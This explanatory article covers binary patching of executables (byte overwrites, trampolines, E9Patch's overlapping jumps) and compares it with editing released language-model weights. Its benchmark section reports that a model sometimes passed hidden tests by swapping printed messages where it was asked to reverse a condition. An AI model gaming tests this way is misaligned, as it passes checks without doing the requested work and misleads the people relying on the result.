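# Patching executables without source code, and how far the method carries over to editing released model weights

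## What a released program and a released model contain

Binary patching means changing a compiled program without its source code, by altering the file that the computer runs. *From hack to elaborate technique* (Wenzl, Merzdovnik and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 67 publications, traces it back to the 1960s, when programmers altered running programs on the PDP-1, an early minicomputer. It is still needed because, as *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) notes, the source may be lost or belong to someone else, and sometimes nobody can repeat the original build.

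A neural network can be edited in a similar way. A developer who releases a model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone who downloads them can overwrite some of them. Researchers first used formulas to do this. In 2026 they also had language models inspect another network's weights and write the changes themselves. *Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026) and *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) both report such experiments.

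### From source code to an executable

A programmer writes source code in a language such as C. A compiler translates it into machine instructions, the elementary operations of a processor, and a linker combines the compiled pieces and assigns each one an address in memory. The result is an executable file. Its headers describe the file's layout, and the rest is divided into sections, typically one for instructions and others for constants, text strings and global variables. Linux uses the ELF format for executables, and Windows uses PE.

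Each instruction is a pattern of bits. On AArch64, the 64-bit Arm architecture, every instruction takes 32 bits, divided into fields for the operation, the registers (small storage cells in the processor) and any constant. Changing one field does not affect the other bits. Chacón Sartori gives the example of two instructions, one for comparing signed numbers and one for comparing unsigned numbers, that differ in a single bit. On x86-64, the architecture of most desktop computers, instructions vary in length.

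Engel, Verbeek and colleagues (2026), in *Adding Compilation Metadata To Binaries To Make Disassembly Decidable*, print a small x86-64 function that returns either 0 or 42. Its last eight bytes are these, in hexadecimal:

`48 C7 C0 2A 00 00 00` = `mov rax, 42`

`C3` = `ret`

The first instruction puts 42 (2A in hexadecimal) into rax, the register from which the caller reads the result. The second returns control to the caller.

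A processor executes instructions in sequence until it meets a jump or a call. The resulting order of execution is the program's control flow. Many jumps store the distance to their target instead of its address, which makes it hard to insert anything. In the same function, a five-byte jump at address 0x4017 leads to the `ret` at 0x4023. The next instruction after the jump begins at 0x401C, so the stored distance is 7. If someone inserts one byte before the `mov`, the `ret` moves to 0x4024 and the distance should become 8, but the old jump still covers 7 bytes and lands on the last byte of the `mov`. A small table after the function also holds distances, which the program uses to compute the target of another jump, and its first entry would have to change from −16 to −17. In the worst case, according to Wenzl and colleagues, adding or removing an instruction means updating every branch target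 in the program.

### What stripping removes and a disassembler recovers

A program runs without the names that its programmer chose. Compilers can leave them in the file as a symbol table, together with debugging information, but many vendors strip out both before release. *SK2Decompile* (2025) gives an example with functions called `deadlock_search` and `change_victim`. After stripping, analysis tools can show only placeholders made from addresses, such as `sub_FFB80`.

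A disassembler turns the bytes back into readable instructions. Linear sweep decodes one instruction after another from the beginning of a section, so it can mistake data for code. Recursive traversal follows the jumps and decodes only what they reach, so it can miss code when the program computes a jump's target at run time.

Engel and colleagues give an example of the first mistake. A program jumps over one byte of data, 2A, to a `ret` instruction, whose code is C3. A disassembler that reads the bytes in order takes the two together as 2A C3, a valid subtraction instruction, so the `ret` disappears from the listing. The same file also contains the number 0x4003, which looks like it could be an address inside the program but is just a number. If an editor moves the code and adjusts 0x4003 as though it were an address, the program breaks.

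These questions are undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly for every program, but everyday results are much better than this worst case suggests. Wenzl and colleagues cite a comparison of disassemblers in which linear methods did very well on the output of recent compilers. Still, *No More Translation at Runtime* (2026) describes perfect disassembly as elusive after decades of research. Engel and colleagues point out that the compiler has all the information needed to answer these questions when it builds the file, but then discards it. They propose storing a compact record of this information in the executable, at about 17% of the size of ordinary debugging information, without revealing the source code.

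Once a disassembler has found the right instruction boundaries, the meaning of each instruction is exact. For example, `mov rax, 42` sets the register `rax` to 42 on every x86-64 processor. But the listing doesn't show whether 42 is a temperature limit or an error code, so anyone patching the program has to work that out from the surrounding code.

### What a checkpoint contains

A checkpoint is a saved set of a model's weights, released for download, usually with a few small files. Alibaba's Qwen team, for example, publishes Qwen3.5-2B as a 4.55 GB weights file and a 2.91 kB configuration file, along with a tokenizer, which splits text into the units (tokens) that the model processes, and a template for formatting conversations. The configuration file specifies the model's architecture, meaning the kinds, number and sizes of its layers. A general-purpose library uses this file to build an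 empty network, then loads the weights into it.

The weights file is simple compared with an executable. In safetensors, a common format for weights, the first eight bytes give the length of a header. The header lists every tensor (an array of numbers, such as a matrix) with its name, number type, shape, and the positions where its bytes begin and end. The numbers follow the header. Anyone can compute exactly which bytes hold the entry in row 5, column 900 of a given matrix, and there are no jumps to correct after changing it, but the file contains no description of what that entry is for.

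Many checkpoints store their weights in bf16, a two-byte format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. It covers a huge range of sizes but keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Between 1 and 2, the representable numbers are 1/128 apart. Around 0.02 they are about 0.00012 apart, so if an editor adds 0.00005 to a stored weight of that size, rounding returns the weight to its original value. Koltcov and colleagues therefore compute each edit at 32-bit precision and round the sum to bf16 at the end.

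### One transformer block

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of blocks with the same general design. For each token the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Every block reads from this vector and adds something to it. In the notation of Koltcov and colleagues, slightly simplified, a block turns the vector h into h′ and then into the input of the next block:

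`h′ = h + Attn(Norm(h))`

`h_next = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′))`

Norm rescales the vector to a standard size. Attn, the attention layer, brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called the feed-forward layer, works on each token separately. Most of the weight edits discussed here change the MLP layer. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, the model that Koltcov and colleagues edited, the MLP layers hold 75% of all weights.

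An MLP layer has three matrices. Two of them, W_gate and W_up, turn the incoming vector x into a list of activations a(x), one number for each neuron:

`a(x) = SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)`

SiLU is a smooth function that squeezes large negative numbers to almost zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A neuron's activation is therefore the product of two measurements of x, one of which works like a dimmer for the other. The third matrix, the down-projection W_down, turns the activations into the layer's output:

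`output = W_down a(x)`

Multiplying a matrix by a list of numbers amounts to adding up the matrix's columns, each multiplied by the matching number. If d_i is column i of W_down, then

`output = a_1(x) d_1 + a_2(x) d_2 + … + a_n(x) d_n`

Neuron i adds column i, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. For example, a toy layer with a two-dimensional stream might have three neurons with columns (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). If an input produces the activations 3, 0 and −1, the layer adds 3·(1, 0) + 0·(0, 2) − 1·(1, 1) = (2, −1). Adding a small vector Δ to the third column changes the layer's output on any input by Δ times the third neuron's activation, which is −Δ in this example.

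Real layers are much wider. Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that recurs in the experiments on weight editing, lists 24 blocks, a residual stream of 1,024 numbers and 3,584 neurons per MLP layer. In three out of four blocks, a mechanism that needs less computation replaces standard attention, but every block has an MLP layer. The layer's down-projection is a matrix of 1,024 rows and 3,584 columns, so each neuron corresponds to one column of 1,024 numbers. The file stores the matrix row by row, so consecutive numbers in a column are 7,168 bytes apart.

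After the last block, the model compares the residual stream with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the scores determine the probabilities of the next token. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process, so small changes can grow. Koltcov and colleagues had their model always pick the most probable token, and they note that an edit that changes even one choice alters all the text that follows.

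### What counts as the source of a model

A compiler can rebuild a program from its source code. The closest equivalent for a model is its training data, its training code and the recipe, which specifies what data to use, in what proportions and order, and with what settings. Most developers who release weights withhold at least part of this. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) documents an exception, a Swiss family of models released with its datasets, training and evaluation code, and major intermediate checkpoints so that outsiders can retrace every stage.

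People in the free software world disagree about whether weights count as source. The Linux distribution Debian accepts only software that meets its free software guidelines into its main archive. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), a proposal later withdrawn, would have ruled out models released without their original training data or program. Commenting on *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG* (2025) on the news site LWN, a reader called kleptog argued that a binary is good only for running, whereas people can study weights, modify them and build new models from them. The claim about binaries is too strong, since people have been patching them for sixty years. The claim about weights is right, but it does not settle whether they are source. In a May 2025 message to a Debian mailing list, one writer accepted that weights are enough for some modifications but doubted that they are enough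 for all. The writer added that source should also reveal how a thing was made, and one cannot learn what choices went into the training by analysing the weights.

The Open Source Initiative maintains the best-known definition of open source. Version 1.0 of its definition for AI requires the "preferred form" for modifying a system to include the parameters, the complete code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not require all the data. The organisation's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* rejects equating training data with source code. It contrasts models with the Linux kernel, which anyone can reliably rebuild from its source, whereas even a model's creators have trouble repeating a training run.

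A programmer who has the source can fix one line, recompile, and expect the rest of the program to behave as before. A developer who has all of a model's data and code can correct the data and train again, but this will produce a different set of weights, at great expense, with no assurance that only the fault has changed. Editing the existing weights is therefore attractive even to developers who have the data and code. The Open Source Initiative in effect concedes this by including the parameters in the preferred form for modifying a model, whereas no one would list the old executable among the things needed to modify a program.

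Weights do carry traces of their training data, which researchers have begun to read. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, compared a model's weights before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and searched a public collection of texts for ones that would produce a similar change. On a task of sorting news by topic, a model trained on the texts they found reached 80% accuracy, against 65% with randomly chosen texts and 88% for the benchmark they were trying to match. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, estimate what proportion of a fine-tuned model's training data came from each domain. Their average error was as low as 0.046 per share with the older language model BERT and 0.104 with GPT-2. Roughly as a decompiler does for programs, these methods produce a workable substitute for the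 source. Both use the original model's weights as well as the fine-tuned model's, and neither explains what an individual weight does.

### Patching in place

A patch changes part of an existing program or model file and leaves the rest as it was. The bytes or weights it changes are called the patch site. In a function that returns 42, overwriting the byte 2A with 2B makes the result 43. The file keeps its length, no address moves, and the operating system loads the program as before. When new code does not fit into the old space, a patcher can put it elsewhere and send control flow there through a trampoline, which is added code that later returns to the original program.

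Patching weights in place means replacing a matrix W with W + Δ, where Δ has the same shape as W and, in a small patch, is zero almost everywhere. The tensors keep their names and sizes, and the same library loads them. Koltcov and colleagues checked that an edit with Δ = 0 throughout reproduced the original answers character for character, so the editing procedure itself does not change them. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, the editing model could change the weights inside the transformer blocks but not the architecture, the token vectors or the output layer.

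Patching differs from several other ways of changing behaviour that can look similar from outside. Recompiling produces a new executable in which a one-line change may shift thousands of addresses. Retraining produces new weights from scratch. Fine-tuning is closer to patching because it starts from the existing weights and its result usually loads in the same way. But in fine-tuning a person chooses the examples and the goal, and gradient descent chooses the numbers, often changing nearly all of them a little. In patching, a person or a program works out the particular change and where to put it. Activation steering leaves the weights alone and adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs, so it requires modified software to run the model. It still closely resembles patching, because a column of W_down is itself a vector that the layer adds to the stream whenever its neuron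 is active. Koltcov and colleagues describe an edit to such a column as a steering vector with a condition attached.

Maintainers trust a small binary patch because they can name the address it changes and look up what the new instruction does. They also know that a run that never reaches the changed instruction will behave exactly as before, and that a patch tested on one copy of the file will work on every identical copy. The patch's size has little to do with this trust. The same kind of edit can now be made to a file of weights, where the bytes are easier to find but it is much harder to tell what they do. The properties that make a binary patch safe may not all hold for an edit to weights.

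## Changing a program by overwriting bytes

The simplest binary patch replaces some bytes of an executable with the same number of different bytes. The user finds the right place with a disassembler, then types over the bytes in a hex editor, which displays the file as hexadecimal numbers. The programmer Dan Luu writes in *Editing binaries* (2014) that he needs to do this a few times a year, when he has no other option.

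Some reasons for patching a program are mundane. Many programs work out what an x86 processor can do from its model number instead of from the flags that list its features. On a chip from a company other than Intel or AMD, such a program may ignore fast instructions that the chip supports, or fail to run at all. The user can report the bug, but editing the check is much quicker. Another reason is to fix bugs in closed-source software.

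Luu also describes a startup that accidentally sent its customers an unfinished internal version through its automatic updater. Staff understood the problem within a minute, when about 0.03% of users had the bad version. But the updater accepted only higher version numbers, so they could not resend the last good version. They rebuilt it under a new number, which took an hour, and by then 2% of users had the bad version. Overwriting the version number in the good executable would have taken about a minute. Even so, Luu advises against trying this for the first time in an emergency, because a bad patch could break the updater itself. Even after a trial run, Luu would want several experienced patchers to review the change. Luu says switching off the update server would have been much less dangerous.

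### Finding, encoding, writing and testing

The tutorial *Binary Patching* goes through the procedure with a small x86-64 function that adds 1 to its argument and should add 2. The patcher first looks for the instruction that decides the behaviour. In this case the disassembler's listing has only one candidate:

`8D 47 01` = `lea 0x1(%rdi),%eax`

The instruction adds 1 to the argument and puts the sum in the return-value register. The function begins at byte 0x40 of the file and the instruction comes four bytes later, so the patch site starts at 0x44. In a larger program, a debugger can pause execution at a chosen function and list the instructions there.

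The last byte looks like the constant 1. To confirm this and encode the replacement, the tutorial uses an assembler, which translates written instructions into bytes. For the same instruction with a 2, the assembler returns `8D 47 02`. The patcher then writes these three bytes over the old ones at 0x44.

A patched file needs two kinds of check. The tutorial recommends saving the listing before patching, editing a copy to show the intended result, and comparing that copy with a new listing of the patched file. This catches a wrong offset or a mistyped byte. The patcher also has to run the program. The tutorial's checklist includes a test that detects the bug in the original and passes on the patched version, and a check that nothing has changed in unexpected places. Running the test on the original matters because a test that passes on both files doesn't show that the patch fixed the bug.

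### Why the length must not change

Inserting even one byte moves everything after it, so jumps across the insertion land in the wrong place. During linking, relocation information lists the places in the file that refer to addresses. A patcher could use this list to correct all those references, but the linker usually discards it when it finishes, as *Bare-Metal Binary Modification* (2020) explains.

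A tool can recover some of the references. According to Wenzl and colleagues, jumps with a fixed target are generally easy to update, but no algorithm can find every target that a program computes while running. Pixie, a 1986 tool that inserted counting instructions into programs, handled these targets with a table that translated every old address into a new one. It also had to keep a copy of the original program, and its output was more than twice the size of the original. Replacing bytes with the same number of new bytes avoids the problem because nothing moves.

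A shorter replacement leaves spare bytes, which the patcher has to fill. For example, `mov rax, 42` takes seven bytes, but `mov eax, 42` has the same effect in five:

`48 C7 C0 2A 00 00 00` = `mov rax, 42`

`B8 2A 00 00 00` = `mov eax, 42`

If the patcher writes only the five new bytes, the last two old bytes, `00 00`, remain. The processor reads them as an instruction to add a number to the memory at the address in `rax`, which is now 42, and the program crashes. The patcher therefore overwrites them with `90 90`. On x86, the byte `90` is a no-operation instruction, or NOP, and the processor simply moves on to the next instruction.

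A patch can also remove an instruction by overwriting it with NOPs. Luu's toy program prints one message if the user supplied an argument and another if not. Replacing its six-byte conditional jump and its five-byte unconditional jump with NOPs makes it print both messages every time. People who study malware use the same method to disable its checks for a debugger.

A longer replacement is harder to fit. Wenzl and colleagues note that compilers pack code tightly, with no gaps except some padding. A patcher can use that padding or overwrite a function that the program never calls. Otherwise, the patcher needs a trampoline to code placed elsewhere. Even a replacement of the right length is safe only if the patcher knows which registers hold the inputs, where the result should go, and which registers must keep their values because later instructions read them.

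### Turning a minimum into a maximum

One of the tasks in Chacón Sartori's study of direct editing asks for a function that returns the smaller of two numbers to return the larger instead. On AArch64 the reference solution changes a single byte. A compiler can implement the original function with two instructions:

`cmp w0, w1`

`csel w0, w0, w1, le`

The numbers arrive in the registers `w0` and `w1`. The first instruction compares them and records the outcome in the processor's condition flags. The second, "conditional select", reads the flags. If the first number is less than or equal to the second (`le`), it keeps `w0` as the result, and otherwise it copies `w1` into `w0`. Arm's *CSEL* (2026) specifies how the 32 bits of this instruction divide into fields:

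| Bits | Field | Value here | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | sf | 0 | use 32-bit registers |
| 30–21 | fixed | 0011010100 | part of the operation code |
| 20–16 | Rm | 00001 | second source, `w1` |
| 15–12 | cond | 1101 | condition, `le` |
| 11–10 | fixed | 00 | part of the operation code |
| 9–5 | Rn | 00000 | first source, `w0` |
| 4–0 | Rd | 00000 | destination, `w0` |

In hexadecimal, these bits are 1A81D000, where the digit D is the condition field. The instruction selects the larger number if the condition is "greater than or equal" (`ge`), whose code is 1010, or A in hexadecimal. The new instruction is therefore 1A81A000.

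The file stores each instruction with its least significant byte first, so the four bytes appear in the opposite order from the number:

`00 D0 81 1A` = `csel w0, w0, w1, le`

`00 A0 81 1A` = `csel w0, w0, w1, ge`

The patch changes D0 to A0 in the second byte. The first half of that byte is the condition. The other half contains two fixed bits and part of a register number, so it has to stay 0. Given 3 and 8, the patched function returns 8 because 3 is not greater than or equal to 8.

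An even smaller patch would change D0 to C0, which flips just one bit and sets the condition to "greater than" (`gt`, code 1100). This also works, because it chooses differently from the larger patch only when the numbers are equal, and then both registers hold the same value. For the same reason, compilers differ in which condition they use in the original instruction. Schütt (2024), in a discussion of *Combine select to integer minmax*, a proposed change to the LLVM compiler, notes that "less than" and "less than or equal" are equivalent when computing a minimum. Another build of this program might therefore contain B0 where this one has D0, so the patcher has to work from the bytes of the actual file.

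Good tests for this patch would include two different numbers in both orders, a pair of equal numbers and a pair with a negative number. The negative number matters because AArch64 has separate conditions for signed and unsigned comparison. Arm's *The A64 Instruction Set* (2017) lists "signed greater than" as 1100 and "unsigned higher" as 1000. In an unsigned comparison, the bits of −1 represent 4,294,967,295, so −1 would count as larger than 1.

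Adding logic takes far more bytes than changing a condition. In the tasks that add a guard, a check that the original program lacks, Chacón Sartori's reference change reaches 49 bytes, enough for a dozen instructions. The check needs its own instructions and can shift the rest of the function's instructions to new positions.

### How well language models edit executables

Chacón Sartori tested whether language models could make such edits, using 100 tasks built around AArch64 programs of about 1.5 kilobytes. The tasks fall into 20 families of five variants each. In 15 tasks, the reference solution changes only data, such as text or a table of values. In another 20 it changes a value inside the instructions, in 30 it changes a decision, as in the minimum example, and in 35 it inserts logic.

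In November 2026, six models received each executable as a string of ones and zeros, with a short request for a change. They had one attempt and no tools, and could write up to 60,000 tokens (32,768 for Nemotron-3 Super). They answered with bit sequences to find in the file and their replacements. A program applied the edits and ran the new file on five to eight hidden tests, which covered both the requested change and the behaviour that should stay the same.

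Each model tried each task under ten conditions. The prompt gave one of five levels of source information: nothing, declarations with comments, an older version of the source, the current source file, or the exact change to the source. Each level came with and without a disassembler listing. This makes 6,000 runs, 500 for each cell of this table:

| Model | Solved with bits only | Solved with listing |
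|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 89 (18%) | 190 (38%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 69 (14%) | 112 (22%) |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 25 (5%) | 90 (18%) |
| MiniMax-M3 | 47 (9%) | 142 (28%) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 238 (48%) | 490 (98%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 491 (98%) | 498 (nearly 100%) |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash could write the edits but struggled to decode the bits. Without the listing, about half of its runs reached the output limit before answering. With the listing, none did, its answers were 83% shorter, and the cost per solved task fell from 11 cents to 1.2 cents. Claude Opus 5.5 hardly needed the listing. The other four models failed most tasks even when they could read the instructions, so decoding was not their only difficulty.

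The listing also made source code largely unnecessary. Without the listing, DeepSeek solved 33 of 100 tasks from the bits alone and 60 when it also had the full source file. With the listing and no source, it solved 96. This is the study's most useful result for someone patching a program whose source is lost.

When given only the bits, the weaker models did best on changes to data. gpt-oss-120b solved 63 of the 75 runs that required a change to data, but only 26 of the 425 that required new instructions. In 20 of those 26, it avoided writing new instructions. Asked to reverse a condition, it might instead swap the two messages that the program prints. This passes the hidden tests, but in a larger program the condition might also control something else, which the swap would leave unchanged. Even with the listing, none of the four weaker models solved more than 6.3% of the runs that required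 inserting logic, whereas DeepSeek solved 171 of 175 and Claude solved all of them.

The stronger models often changed fewer bytes than recompiling would. Claude did so in 209 of the 423 instruction edits it got right when given the listing. But a smaller edit is not always cleaner. One successful edit made room for a new check by deleting the instruction that sets the frame pointer, a register that debuggers often use to trace which function called which. The hidden tests did not cover whether this tracing still worked.

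### How the edits failed

Of the 3,519 unsolved runs, 2,971 never reached the tests because the model ran out of tokens, gave no edit, or gave one that could not be applied. Some of these edits had the bytes in the wrong order. A listing prints the instruction from the minimum example as 1A81D000, but the file stores those bytes in reverse, so a model that searches for `1A 81 D0 00` will not find them. Chacón Sartori counted 242 runs with this error, 228 of them with the listing, and found that reversing the bytes would have solved 65 of the 242. An editing tool could detect these errors automatically.

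The remaining 548 runs produced a file that failed at least one test. Chacón Sartori sorted them by the step that went wrong:

- **Wrong place** (219 runs): the edit missed the function or data that the reference solution changes.
- **Wrong change** (292 runs): the edit was in the right region, but the new behaviour was still wrong.
- **Broke the rest** (37 runs): the new behaviour worked, but a test of the old behaviour failed.

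The last figure understates how often runs broke the program's old behaviour. A run counts as "broke the rest" only if nothing else went wrong, but tests of the old behaviour failed in more than half of the 548 runs. The listing helped most with finding the right place to edit. With bits only, 90 of gpt-oss-120b's 103 test failures came from editing the wrong place, while with the listing the most common cause was making the wrong change.

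Claude failed 11 of its 1,000 runs, and in ten of them the edited code differed from the compiler's version by one bit. Eight of those ten came from a family of programs that reject arguments above an upper limit and had to be changed to also reject those below a lower limit. Compilers can check both limits with one comparison. To accept only numbers from 10 to 20, the program subtracts 10 and rejects the result if it is greater than 10 in an unsigned comparison. An argument of 5 gives −5, which an unsigned comparison treats as a number above four billion, so the program rejects it. Claude wrote the subtraction correctly but kept the original signed comparison, so the program accepted 5 because −5 is not greater than 10.

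The same error recurred when the prompts were repeated. Chacón Sartori gave Claude the ten prompts for this family that had neither code nor a listing, six times each counting the original runs. Claude solved 17 of the 60 runs, and all 43 failures kept the signed comparison. Writing the file in hexadecimal instead of bits did not help, but adding the listing did. The eleventh failure was a miscount. The edit searched for 12 NOPs in a row to find its place in the file, but there were 13.

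### What the small programs leave out

These results are weaker evidence about ordinary software than the high scores suggest. Each executable is 1.5 kilobytes and less than half of it is code, which leaves room for only about 160 instructions, so there are few wrong places to make the edit. The programs also have little unrelated behaviour to break, and a handful of tests can cover much of it. Every task changes one line of source code, whereas Li and Paxson, cited by Chacón Sartori, found a median of 7 changed lines in security fixes and 16 in other bug fixes.

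Larger files would also need a different procedure. Written as bits, an executable takes nine characters per byte, so a one-megabyte program would fill about nine million characters. A tool would first have to select the relevant function to give the model, and if it selected the wrong one, the model could not find the patch site. On x86-64, where instructions vary in length, the model would also have to make each replacement fit.

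The programs were also unusually easy to add code to. Chacón Sartori compiled them with an option that leaves padding after the function, and 34 of the 35 reference solutions that insert logic put part of the new code there. Without that padding, the new code would have had to go elsewhere in the file, with jumps to it and back.

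## Redirecting execution when the new code does not fit

A patch that is too long for its site needs a trampoline. The patcher overwrites the site with a jump to the added code, a technique called inline hooking. The new code runs first, then a copy of the instructions that the jump overwrote, and a second jump returns to the original program. *Detours* (Hunt and Brubacher, 1999) traces the technique to the beginnings of digital computing, when programmers found it much more practical than recompiling a whole application.

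### The jump there and back

Suppose an x86-64 program has this seven-byte instruction at address 0x401136, and a patch has to run a 32-byte check before it:

`48 8B 05 34 12 00 00` = `mov rax, [rip+0x1234]`

The instruction loads a number from memory into `rax`. The register `rip` holds the address of the next instruction, so the number is stored 0x1234 bytes past the end of the current instruction. The patcher has free space for new code at 0x500000.

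The jump takes five bytes: E9, then a four-byte distance. As Oracle's *x86 Assembly Language Reference Manual* explains, the distance counts from the next instruction, here at 0x401136 + 5 = 0x40113B, so it is:

`0x500000 − 0x40113B = 0xFEEC5`

Stored with the least significant byte first, this becomes C5 EE 0F 00. The whole patch looks like this:

| Address | Bytes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0x401136 | E9 C5 EE 0F 00 | jump to the new code |
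| 0x40113B | 90 90 | filler that never runs |
| 0x500000 | 32 bytes | the new check |
| 0x500020 | 48 8B 05 4A 23 F0 FF | the displaced load, corrected |
| 0x500027 | E9 11 11 F0 FF | jump back to 0x40113D |

The displaced load needs a correction because its address is relative. In its old place it read from 0x40113D + 0x1234 = 0x402371. An exact copy at 0x500020 would instead read from 0x500027 + 0x1234 = 0x50125B. The copy needs a distance of 0x402371 − 0x500027 = −0xFDCB6 to reach the original number. Relative jumps and calls need the same correction.

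Raymond Chen (2022), a Windows developer at Microsoft, describes crashes caused by another company's hook, which had copied a `rip`-relative jump unchanged. The programmer who wrote the 32-bit version of the hook guessed that the company had overlooked this code when it added 64-bit support. In 32-bit code the same kind of jump contains a full address, so an exact copy still works.

The new code also has to leave the registers and condition flags as the rest of the program expects them. In Kprobes, a system for inserting measurements into the Linux kernel, the added code saves the registers, calls the user's code, restores the registers, runs the displaced instructions and jumps back, as Keniston, Panchamukhi and Hiramatsu explain in *Kernel Probes (Kprobes)*.

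If the instruction at the site is shorter than the five-byte jump, the jump also overwrites part of the next one. Hunt and Brubacher's Detours, a Microsoft library for hooking Windows functions, therefore copies whole instructions from the start of a function until it has at least five bytes. It stores the copy, followed by a jump back to the rest of the original function, as a function that the new code can call. This lets the new code run before, after or instead of the original function. On a 200 MHz processor, a hook added less than 400 nanoseconds to each call.

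### Where the new code can go

A few instructions may fit into the padding between functions, but anything larger usually needs a new section in the file. According to Wenzl and colleagues, a program patched this way differs from the original only at the patch sites and in the added section. The headers usually change too, because the operating system has to load the new code into memory and allow the processor to execute it.

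*Binary Rewriting without Control Flow Recovery* (Duck, Gao and Roychoudhury, 2020) describes E9Patch, a tool for patching Linux programs. The tool appends the new code to the end of the file so that no existing data moves. It also adds a small loader and changes the program's entry point, the address where execution starts, to the loader's address. The loader maps the new code into memory and then jumps to the original entry point.

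The new code must be within reach of the jump. x86-64 has no direct jump that takes a full 64-bit address. The longest one uses a signed four-byte distance, which covers about 2 GB in either direction. AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors, therefore sets aside space for added code within 2 GB of the functions it hooks (see its source file *interception_win.cpp*). On AArch64, a branch always fits over the instruction it replaces, but it reaches only 128 MB in either direction (Meng and Liu, *Incremental CFG Patching for Binary Rewriting*, 2021).

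A patcher can often redirect calls to a shared library without changing any instructions. A Windows program has an import table that lists the library functions it needs. When the program starts, Windows fills in their addresses, and the program calls the functions through this table. Changing an entry redirects every call that uses it. Hunt and Brubacher point out that this misses calls made inside the library and calls through addresses that the program looked up separately.

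On Linux, a user can set the variable `LD_PRELOAD` to load a chosen library first, so that its functions replace others of the same name. *MallocSan* (Belkhiri, Dagenais and Lamothe, 2026) uses this to intercept a program's requests for memory and check later accesses for errors. It works on closed-source programs and leaves the executable on disk unchanged.

### Sites shorter than five bytes

Many x86-64 instructions are shorter than a five-byte jump, so writing a jump over one of them also overwrites at least part of the next. This is safe only if no other part of the program jumps to that next instruction, which is hard to establish. A debugger avoids the problem with a one-byte breakpoint instruction, CC, which interrupts the program and passes control to a handler. But the interruption is slower than a jump. In Keniston and colleagues' figures, a Kprobes breakpoint typically takes 0.5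 to 1 microsecond each time, compared with 0.07 to 0.1 microseconds for a jump.

E9Patch uses jumps that overlap the following instructions without breaking them. Duck and colleagues explain this with a pair of instructions, of which the patcher wants to replace the first:

`48 89 03` = `mov [rbx], rax`

`48 83 C0 20` = `add rax, 32`

A five-byte jump would cover all of the first instruction and the bytes `48 83` of the second. The trick, called instruction punning, is to leave those two bytes alone and use them as the end of the jump's distance:

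`E9 ?? ?? 48 83`

Execution that reaches the first instruction takes the jump, while execution that reaches the second starts at `48 83` and performs the addition as before. The patcher can choose only the two bytes marked with question marks, so the jump has 65,536 possible targets. In this example, they all lie almost 2 GB before the site, which is below address zero if the program is loaded at a low address.

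E9Patch then tries padding the jump with extra prefix bytes, which don't affect what an x86 jump does but shift its distance onto different bytes. With two prefixes the jump becomes `48 26 E9 48 83 C0 20`, whose distance is 0x20C08348, or about 550 million bytes forward. That direction is valid, but the new code must start at the exact address where the jump lands.

If padding also fails, E9Patch moves another instruction out of the way, which Duck and colleagues call eviction. It can replace the `add` with a jump to a copy of it, which changes the bytes after the patch site and therefore the distances that the jump at the patch site can cover. Or it can evict an instruction up to about 128 bytes away and use the space for a five-byte jump to the new code. The patch site then needs only a two-byte short jump to that space.

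Duck and colleagues used this last method to repair a real security bug in code for reading RAR archives. The program freed some memory but did not set a flag, so it could later use the freed memory. The developers' fix added a line of source code to set the flag. In the executable, the nearest suitable site was a two-byte instruction at 0x422A61, and every simpler method failed there. E9Patch therefore evicted a four-byte instruction at 0x422AD1 and put two overlapping jumps in its place:

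| Address | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0x422A61 | 89 DD | EB 70 |
| 0x422AD1 | F6 43 18 02 | E9 00 E9 02 |
| 0x422AD5 | 74 27 49 | 74 27 49 |

`EB 70` is a short jump to 0x422AD3, the third byte of the evicted instruction. The bytes starting there, `E9 02 74 27 49`, form a jump to the code that sets the flag. When execution reaches 0x422AD1 in the ordinary way, the processor decodes `E9 00 E9 02 74`, a jump to the copy of the evicted instruction. The patch works and changes only five bytes of the original code, though Duck and colleagues call the result spaghetti code.

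They also tested E9Patch on two far larger jobs, patching every jump instruction in a program and patching every instruction that might write to dynamically allocated memory. On a standard set of benchmark programs, ordinary jumps and punning alone could patch 73% of the jump instructions and 82% of the writes. Adding padding and eviction raised both figures above 99.9%. Across all the programs, including Chrome and Firefox, E9Patch failed to patch 1,098 of about 10.5 million sites. Most of the failures were in programs that reserve large areas of memory and so leave little room for new code.

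The added code in these tests only ran the displaced instruction and returned, yet the benchmark programs took 111% longer with every jump patched and 65% longer with every write patched. A repair at a single site would normally slow the program far less, because the overhead depends on how often execution reaches the patched sites. E9Patch remains in use. Belkhiri and colleagues apply it to the most frequently executed sites that their own tool cannot patch efficiently while the program runs.

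### Rewriters that recover control flow first

A different kind of tool first works out where every jump in the program can lead, a step called control-flow recovery. The result is a graph of short instruction sequences connected by jumps. If the graph is complete, the tool can move instructions, insert new code directly between them and correct every jump, so the program runs without detours.

Duck and colleagues argue that this approach breaks down on large programs. If an analysis has a 99% chance of handling a small program without an error, its chance on a program 100 times larger is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. At 1,000 times the size, the chance is close to zero, and Chrome is about 1,200 times the size of `ls`, the Linux command that lists files. The calculation assumes that errors are equally likely everywhere and that a single error ruins the result.

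Meng and Liu avoid the second assumption. Their tool rewrites the control flow it can recover, uses trampolines to redirect the rest, and can leave difficult functions unchanged. It rewrote more than 99% of the functions in a set of benchmarks, with an average slowdown below 1%, and 99.93% of the functions in Firefox's main library.

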